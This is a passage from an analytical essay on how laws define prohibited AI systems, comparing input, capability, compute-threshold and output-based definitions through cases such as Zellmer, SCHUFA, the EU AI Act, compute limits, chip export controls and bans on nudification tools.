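4. It compared the signature with stored "face templates" of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

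Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had none for Zellmer. The federal trial court ruled against Zellmer, reasoning that Facebook could not get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning because the statute protects any "person", but it still ruled against Zellmer. Judge Nelson's opinion in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) held that an "identifier" must be able to identify someone, so the statute does not cover a scan of face geometry that can't, even though its list of identifiers includes such scans.

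The opinion adopted a distinction from *Hazlitt*, an earlier case against Apple. Apple had argued that it didn't use its face scans to identify people, and an Illinois federal court answered that the statute applies if the scans *could* identify them. A company therefore can't avoid BIPA by promising not to identify anyone. The courts have in effect added a definition based on capability to one based on inputs.

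This reading reduces overbreadth, since it excludes a camera app that locates faces only to focus on them. It also makes the statute harder to apply, because anyone can check whether a company scans faces, but whether a scan could identify someone is a technical question. In *Zellmer*, the answer came largely from a Facebook product manager's declaration. Zellmer replied that the signatures could predict age and gender. The court thought this was far too little to identify someone, since gender only halves the pool of candidates, and Facebook's system had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

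The court also relied on evidence that nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers. That doesn't settle much, because face matchers only need to compare one string of numbers with another. It mattered more that Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare with. If Zellmer had opened an account and switched on face recognition, Facebook could have used the same kind of signature to find a name. Identifying someone depended on the database as well as the scan, as with Clearview's algorithm.

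The ruling's scope is uncertain. The court limited it to the evidence before it, and *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute.

### Eight bans in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mixes all these approaches. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, before an amendment on intimate imagery. The table sorts them by what triggers the ban and gives the main condition that narrows each one.

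| Banned practice | Main trigger | Narrowing condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Effect: distorted behaviour and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Effect: the same | The weakness must come from age, disability or social or economic situation |
| (c) Social scoring | Output and effect: a score that leads to detrimental treatment | The treatment must be disproportionate or occur in an unrelated context |
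| (d) Predicting that a person will offend | Output: a risk assessment | It must rest "solely" on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) Building face databases | Input: untargeted scraping | The images must come from the internet or CCTV |
| (f) Inferring emotions | Output: the inferred emotion | Only at work or in education, only from biometric data, with medical and safety exceptions |
| (g) Sorting people by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Output: the inferred trait | Only from biometric data |
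| (h) Live remote biometric identification | Use: by police in public places | Exceptions such as searches for missing people |

Only the ban on untargeted scraping of faces depends mainly on an input. This suits the harm, because people lose control of images of their faces when a company collects them, whether or not anyone ever runs a search. A company could still evade the ban by gathering photographs of particular people from a list, because that isn't "untargeted" scraping. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions, the ban also doesn't apply to collecting faces to train a system that generates pictures of fictitious people.

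Bans (d), (f) and (g) name an output and then limit it by input, which brings back the problem Solove describes. Ban (g) applies if a company infers someone's politics from their face, but not if it infers them from Facebook likes, which are probably better evidence. The word "solely" in ban (d) has a similar weakness. Liberties' *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) objects that it isn't clear whether the word qualifies both profiling and the assessment of personality traits. On either reading, a police force has an incentive to add another kind of evidence to its model and argue that the prediction is no longer based solely on the forbidden kind.

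The social scoring ban handles inference better. It covers scores based on social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, so a company can't escape the ban just by deriving a trait indirectly. Liberties wants these characteristics to include stand-ins such as postcodes. The Dutch tax authorities' fraud detection system used postcodes as an indicator in childcare benefit cases, which disadvantaged poorer people and people with a migrant background.

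Changing a system's inputs can hardly take it outside the manipulation ban, because the ban applies whatever data a system uses. However, the ban's criteria are hard to measure. Liberties asks how anyone would establish that a system "materially" distorted behaviour, or that harm was significant. The Act's explanatory recital refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts", but "important" is also undefined. A regulator can act before harm occurs if harm is "reasonably likely", but the text gives no method for estimating that likelihood.

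### The same mood from words and from a voice

The emotion ban shows what happens when two systems produce the same output from different data. A call centre's managers might want to know which employees are frustrated. One product analyses the pitch, pace and loudness of each employee's voice, while another transcribes the call and analyses the words. Both show the managers the same dashboard, with the same employee marked "frustrated, 80 percent".

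The EU AI Act bans products that infer employees' emotions from their voices, but not products that infer them from transcripts. Article 5(1)(f) refers only to inferring emotions, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data. The Commission's guidelines apply that limit to the ban, which excludes sentiment analysis of written text. They also treat the way someone types as biometric, so an employer may not infer anger from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes but may infer it from the typed message. California's neural data law, by contrast, excludes typing rhythm as nonneural.

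A vendor can therefore move outside the EU ban by adding a transcription step. Transcription removes sighs, a shaking voice and the tone that signals sarcasm, so the product may be less accurate, but language models can infer a good deal from words alone. Employees have the same interest in not having a manager monitor their feelings in both cases. One argument for treating text differently from voice is that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone. Another is that the ban might be too broad without the biometric limit, covering any office assistant that detects anger in an email and suggests a calmer reply.

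The limit is also hard to enforce, even with the developer's help. Some newer models take in sound directly and can return a transcript together with a comment on the speaker's mood. The developer may not know how much the comment is based on the speaker's words and how much on their tone.

California has since removed the distinction for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). According to the summary in Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), the law prohibits AI surveillance tools that can recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state or that can collect neural data. Surveillance tools include those that gather employees' communications, so the law would probably cover both call centre products. The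 ban defines emotion tools by their output and neural tools by their input, and employers must comply with both parts.

If the word "can" in that summary reflects the statute, the emotion part depends on what a product is able to do. Almost any monitoring tool built on a general language model can guess a mood from a message, even if the employer never asks it to. The ban would then have to rely on the requirement that the product be a surveillance tool to exclude ordinary office software.

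### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, an older rule, depends on a system's output. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The rule applies whatever kind of personal data the system used, and whether a model learned the formula or a clerk wrote it.

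SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, gives banks a score for the probability that a person will repay. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan. On that view, perhaps nobody would have been answerable under Article 22 for the automated part, since the bank made the decision without knowing how the score worked.

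The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a loan being refused. The judges said a narrower reading would let companies circumvent the rule by dividing the work between them.

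*SCHUFA* is a useful model for how a ban on AI systems could cover components. Clearview could separate its matcher from its database, but after *SCHUFA* a scoring company can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the last step to its customer. The drawback is that SCHUFA can't tell by examining its own software whether Article 22 applies, because that depends on how heavily each bank relies on the score. A bank may say that its staff also consider other things, so a regulator would need the bank's records of how often employees depart from the score.

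### What can be extracted from a model

European data protection authorities have also had to decide whether a trained model is itself personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request. It rejected an input definition, under which any model trained on personal data would itself be personal data. It also rejected the opposite view that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers.

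Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to a model that meets this test, even though it was trained on personal data.

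This is a capability definition. The board says authorities should look at how the developer selected and filtered the data, and at whether it tested the model against known attacks, such as attempts to make the model repeat its training text or to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Both this rule and the one in *Zellmer* depend on whether numbers derived from personal data could be traced back to a person. The American court accepted a manager's undisputed statement that they could not, while the European board expects developers to test such a claim with attacks.

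Unlike the input rule, the test has the drawback that its result can change even if the model doesn't. The data used to train a model is fixed, but researchers may discover a new attack that lets people extract more from the model. A model that was anonymous in January might therefore not be anonymous in June.

### Deleting the model

American regulators have developed a remedy that closely fits a definition based on input data. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may require it to delete the model along with the data.

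The photo storage app Ever is the clearest example. Its maker, Everalbum, told people that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, and it used faces from users' pictures to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum to delete the former users' photographs, the numerical representations of faces it had made without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The following year the agency obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data without their parents' permission.

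Deletion suits these cases because the wrong was in how the company collected the data. The company loses what it gained from that data but may rebuild the same product with data it obtains lawfully. Rebuilding would defeat the purpose of a ban aimed at what the product does. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said around the time of the settlement that it already had a newer face recognition model that didn't use those photographs, so the deletion did little for anyone worried about face recognition itself.

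Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers, whom staff then followed or confronted. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. Deletion alone would have let the chain install another vendor's system, so the order also barred it from using face recognition for security for five years.

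An order to delete a model also depends on someone knowing what data went into it, and without the developer's records the only evidence may be that the model repeats a distinctive passage. It is unclear how much unlawful data should justify deletion. Everalbum's technology relied heavily on its users' faces, but a large language model might contain a few unlawfully obtained pages among billions. The European board's opinion allows authorities to order the erasure of a model, but only where this is proportionate and lesser measures would not be enough. The FTC's orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide how much unlawful data is enough. If a company has published its model for anyone to download, deleting its own copy does not remove the copies other people have made.

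## Definitions by computing power

It is hard to work out afterwards how much of a large model came from unlawful data. The computing power that went into it is easier, because anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the total. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, the values that training sets, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, so training takes roughly 6N operations per token.

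For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the first model's total, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters.

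### Lines from 10²² to 10²⁶

The 400-billion-parameter model falls between the two thresholds that legislators have adopted, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York. All three laws use the threshold to impose duties, not to ban models. The most detailed text for a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets the treaty's limits far lower than these thresholds.

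| Text | Training compute above | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 and amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, from January 2027 |
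| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |

The example's developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under the American states' compute rules. The model would exceed the draft agreement's limit by a factor of 36. Some models trained with much less compute would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep using models like these but would ban training new ones at that scale.

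The draft also forbids clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such cluster could hardly break the ban. It would, however, pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks.

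Some drafters have set different computing thresholds for different subjects. Executive Order 14110 set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This is sensible, since such a model may be dangerous at a much smaller size. But the drafters had to decide in advance which subject was dangerous, and they used training data to identify the models it covered.

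### Why regulators like to count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute. Developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so the 400-billion-parameter model would take at least 190,000 chip-weeks. A cloud company renting out the chips would notice a job that big without learning anything about the training data.

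Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it exempt small firms. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine more closely.

Training compute has no standard method of measurement, and the choice of what to count has become more important. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and many downstream developers repeat it on the same model, making a running total impractical. The AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

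The legislators' choice to count more than pre-training looks better now. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pre-training could have treated the two models the same.

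### Reaching the same ability with less training

Heim and Koessler also consider compute thresholds fairly hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. If so, premise 3 of the case for output definitions fails here, because the developer could not escape the definition without reducing the harm. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that let developers use less training compute without getting a weaker model. These reductions in compute would change the example as follows.

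| Technique | Estimated effect | The example's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is just under the line | About 2 percent better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute | No reduction; the question is whether the law counts the extra |
| Distillation: training a model on the outputs of another | Up to about 10 times less compute | As little as 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
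| Model expansion: enlarging a trained model and continuing | 20 to 76 percent less compute | 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra inference: letting the finished model compute for longer on each answer | About 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 3.6 × 10²³ |

The figures are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. But any of the last three techniques could move the example below the EU threshold, and extra inference could also move it below the threshold for MIRI's ban.

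Fine-tuning is the easiest case to deal with. Executive Order 14110 didn't make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted, so Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. The AI Act and SB 53 avoid the problem by including it in the total. Fine-tuning by a different company is harder to deal with. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, so it can make fairly large changes without taking on a provider's duties.

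Distillation is the most serious of the four for a legislature that wants a ban. The developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model could train a student model on that model's answers with as little as 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student would do roughly what the teacher does, but it would be well under the EU threshold and exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by only a factor of 3.6. A ban that stopped anyone from training strong teachers would also limit what students could learn. It would offer much less protection if a strong teacher already existed, or if a developer outside the ban sold access to one.

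Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for a saving in computing power of up to tenfold when assessing a distilled model. On the most cautious reading, which applies the full factor of ten, a student trained with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 3.6 × 10²⁵ and be covered again. So would a student trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP that learned little from its teacher, because it would count as 1.1 × 10²⁵. The adjustment also depends on somebody knowing that distillation took place, and a developer can distill by accident, because chatbot answers are all over the web and anyone who collects web pages will train on some of them. For expanded models, the proposed adjustment is the saving of 20 to 76 percent, and the regulator again needs an honest record of where the model came from.

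Changing how computing power is counted can't really solve the problem of extra inference. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators take extra inference into account, but it happens after the developer has finished the model, and often a customer decides how much to buy. If the definition counted it, the same model would be inside or outside the definition depending on who was using it. Cost discourages extra inference at present, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, an answer that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in two or three years.

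Premise 3 is therefore only partly true of compute. A developer can't build the world's most capable model with a hundredth of the usual compute, but one who only wants to match last year's best model, and can train a model on its outputs, can often do so with far less than the usual amount.

### The same ability, cheaper each year

Even if nobody tries to evade a compute threshold, it weakens as training methods improve. Researchers measure this improvement by how many times less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of ability, and their estimates differ widely. The lowest is 1.6 times a year, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with the data and model size held fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a common older figure of 3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025)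 puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimates about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

The choice of estimate determines how long a threshold lasts. Suppose an ability takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The table shows how soon developers could achieve it using less computing power than each limit.

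| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below the EU's 10²⁵ | Below the draft ban's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.7 years | 7.6 years |
| 3 times | 14 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 9 months | 2 years |
| 60 times | 4 months | 10 to 11 months |

The estimates measure different things. Gundlach's excludes improvements in data, while MIRI's is based on whichever model has reached a given level of ability with the least compute so far. MIRI's method seems more relevant to a ban, even if its number is too high, because it takes only one developer to produce the prohibited ability.

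Small developers may benefit less than these rates suggest. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as the compute budget grows, such as the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

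Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that the start-up matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run cost around $500,000 and used about 10²³ FLOP. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, outperformed every openly available base model. Magic measured how well the models predict unseen text, so the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the smaller run would have needed only approval, and the larger one would have been close to the limit for a ban.

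Barnett (2026), also writing for MIRI, accepts in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. As it falls, they have to find and monitor smaller clusters, and the approach stops working if a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous system. Developers might also link many permitted clusters into one large training run. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods. To enforce that restriction, inspectors have to judge what researchers are trying to discover, partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because they can't enforce it by counting operations.

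California tried to account for this drift in its bill SB 1047. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models whose compute made it reasonable to expect them to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model had in 2024. The second part defined models by their output, with a fixed reference year. After industry objected, legislators replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. This change would have narrowed the definition over time instead of widening it, because as chips got cheaper, training with 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than the minimum. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

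### Prediction error as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use pre-training loss in shared safety standards. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and Pachocki also published the company's record of it. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms automatically, since a developer with a more efficient method would reach the limit with less compute.

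The record also gives new evidence that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the record for the evaluation group METR, found that the logarithmic measure of loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

This does not mean that compute thresholds now go out of date seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and only using compute more efficiently undermines a threshold. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research together with much more compute. That would explain the break without a sudden jump in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares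 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens might have distorted the curve, but doubts that the trend is an artefact.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. A total count of compute would include it. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is an example of how much they can gain. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so a regulator would find it hard to compare companies.

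### Thirty years of hardware limits

Export controls have used numerical limits on computing the longest. During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers by their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, exporters to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. By 1999 the limits applied to a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, which Apple advertised as a supercomputer and showed surrounded by army tanks.

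The government kept raising the limits, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, and replaced the measure in 2006. Raising the limits helped keep the rules from covering too many computers, but it did not prevent evasion. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had concluded in 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly because buyers could connect many uncontrolled machines into a powerful cluster.

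A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less accurate over time. Cheaper chips let more companies exceed it with models that have become ordinary, while better algorithms let developers build more of the models that legislators were worried about without reaching it. Regulators then have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and the choice depends on what the models can do.

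The chip controls of the 2020s show how quickly a manufacturer can design around a numerical threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

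In October 2023 the department dropped the connection criterion, so a chip that scored 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of its connection speed. It also added limits on processing power per square millimetre, to stop exporters from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. This time the buyer gave up most of the processing power, but the H20 had very fast memory, which the score didn't measure and which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant licences.

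In January 2026 the department went further and began to consider, case by case, licences to export chips to China if they score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible, with a score more than six times that of the H20. As with MTOPS, officials raised the permitted level, but this time they did so within a few years and partly for commercial reasons.

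The United States has also tried to control models by training compute. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110, so no federal compute threshold for models remained. States then adopted the 10²⁶ figure in their own laws.

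The weights rule would have been harder to enforce than the chip rules. An inspector can test a chip to find its speed. A file of weights shows how many parameters a model has (N) but not how many tokens it was trained on (D), so the inspector would also have needed the developer's training records or a cloud company's bills.

### A ban on buildings

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center" until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release. A site would count if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid to cool the hardware directly. A site of any size would also count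 if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".

Power and cooling are among the easiest triggers to measure, because an inspector could read them from the building plans before anyone installed a chip. The bill also combines neighbouring sites under common control, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by building two 15-megawatt halls side by side. But it could avoid the limit by building them in different counties.

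But the physical test isn't specific to AI, so it would also cover a weather-forecasting supercomputer with the same power and cooling. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a site just under 20 megawatts could hold some 14,000 chips, enough to train the 400-billion-parameter model in about two and a half months. The bill would cover that site only through the words "at scale", which it doesn't define. Existing data centres that weren't upgraded could also keep training models of any kind.

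Some of these flaws are less serious than they would be in a ban on dangerous models, because the bill's sponsor is also worried about electricity bills, the environment and local consent, which data centres affect directly. The power limit is a proxy only for the other harms the bill is meant to address, including job losses and human extinction. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. This export ban would depend on the buyer's intended use, which customs officers can't check against a power limit.

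### Before training and afterwards

Defining prohibited systems by computing power is most useful before a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once someone has trained the model, other governments can't easily confirm that every copy has been deleted, and monitoring its use would mean monitoring very small clusters. A ban on creating such models therefore has to work before they are trained, when there are no outputs to test but an inspector can check how many chips a developer has reserved and for how long.

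Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous ability, and they chose a threshold of 10²⁴ to be cautious. The only way to find out whether the threshold is too high or too low is to test what models near it can do.

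## Definitions by what a system produces

Legislators can define a banned system by the material or behaviour it produces, which avoids most of the slow, specialised work of testing a model's abilities. They have done this mostly for sexual images and companion chatbots.

### The tool and the picture

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates one offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse (CSA) images and another covering "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on both kinds of tool to Article 5 of the AI Act. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) deals with intimate pictures published without consent, including fakes. The *GUARD Act* (2025), a Senate bill, deals with AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.

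| Law | Words that define the target | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, CSA image-generators | a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images | making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tool | Enacted in April 2026; not yet in force in late July |
| UK, nudification tools | a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" | making, adapting or supplying the tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
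| EU AI Act, Article 5 | a system that "generates or manipulates" CSA material, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | selling the tool, putting it into service, or using it for that purpose | In force since 27 July 2026; the ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | a "digital forgery", a fake intimate picture "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | publishing the picture | In force since May 2025; platforms' duty to remove pictures since May 2026 |
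| US, GUARD Act | a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" | letting minors use the tool | Bill; reported to the full Senate in May 2026 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act regulates only the material. Someone who uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it may face up to two years in prison, but the Act doesn't make it an offence to sell the app, or to make the picture and keep it private. Platforms that mainly host users' content must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

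Under British law, making or possessing a CSA image-generator is an offence even if nobody ever produces an image with it. The offence covers programs, electronic information and services, including those that only facilitate the creation of images. A seller therefore can't avoid it by supplying a component and leaving the customer to add the rest, as Clearview could with its matching algorithm. Separate offences cover creating and sharing the images.

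The EU's AI Act regulates the tool and some of its users. Its rules on use apply to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting privately, so cases such as a man making a fake nude of a former partner at home fall to national criminal law. The GUARD Act would leave companion chatbots legal for adults and require companies to keep minors from using them.

Some American state legislators have also sought to regulate nudification tools. A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 proposed civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each time a company unlawfully let someone use the technology.

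### Five verbs and three systems

Two laws that name the same material can cover very different systems, depending on the verb that connects the system to the material. Three systems illustrate this. The first is an app that only undresses people in photographs. The second is a general image model that a company runs on its own servers. It could make such pictures, but safeguards normally stop it. The third is the same model after the company has published its weights, so anyone can download and alter a copy.

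| Wording | Single-purpose app | General model with safeguards | Same model, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "produces" | Covered | Covered if the safeguards ever fail | Covered once a copy does it, though perhaps only against whoever runs that copy |
| "designed to produce" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "made or adapted for" | Covered | Not covered | Original not covered; a copy that someone adapted for the purpose is |
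| "capable of producing" | Covered | Probably covered, because the safeguards suppress the ability without removing it | Covered |
| "can easily be modified to produce" | Covered | Covered only if the company's own power to switch off the safeguards counts | Covered if the safeguards are easy to remove |

A ban that simply said "produces" would make a general model illegal after one failure in a billion pictures. The EU's ban starts with a verb of this sort, "generates or manipulates", but then narrows it. A provider breaks the ban only if at least one of these conditions holds:

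- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the ban therefore extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to providers of general-purpose systems. Whether the ban applies to the company in the example depends on its safeguards.

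"Designed to produce" is the easiest wording to evade, because the developer controls most of the evidence about design. The seller of a nudifier can call it a fashion tool. The EU's "intended purpose" has the same weakness, because the AI Act takes a system's purpose largely from the provider's instructions, advertising and documentation. A vendor who writes these carefully may still fail the condition about safeguards. The nudification offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* instead depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker built or supplied the thing for nudification. An app's name, advertisements and menus would presumably matter more than its terms of service.

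"Made or adapted for" also covers people who alter someone else's system. It does not apply to the developer of a general model, but it does apply to a person who adapts a copy and, under the CSA offence, to anyone who then possesses that copy or passes it on. The government was still adjusting this wording in March 2026, when it proposed what the Home Office minister Lord Hanson called "minor drafting changes" in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Extracts* (2026). A power in the same Act to authorise testing distinguishes technology "made or adapted" for creating prohibited material from technology that "may be used" to create it, so Parliament evidently accepted that a general model can be capable of producing such material without being a CSA image-generator.

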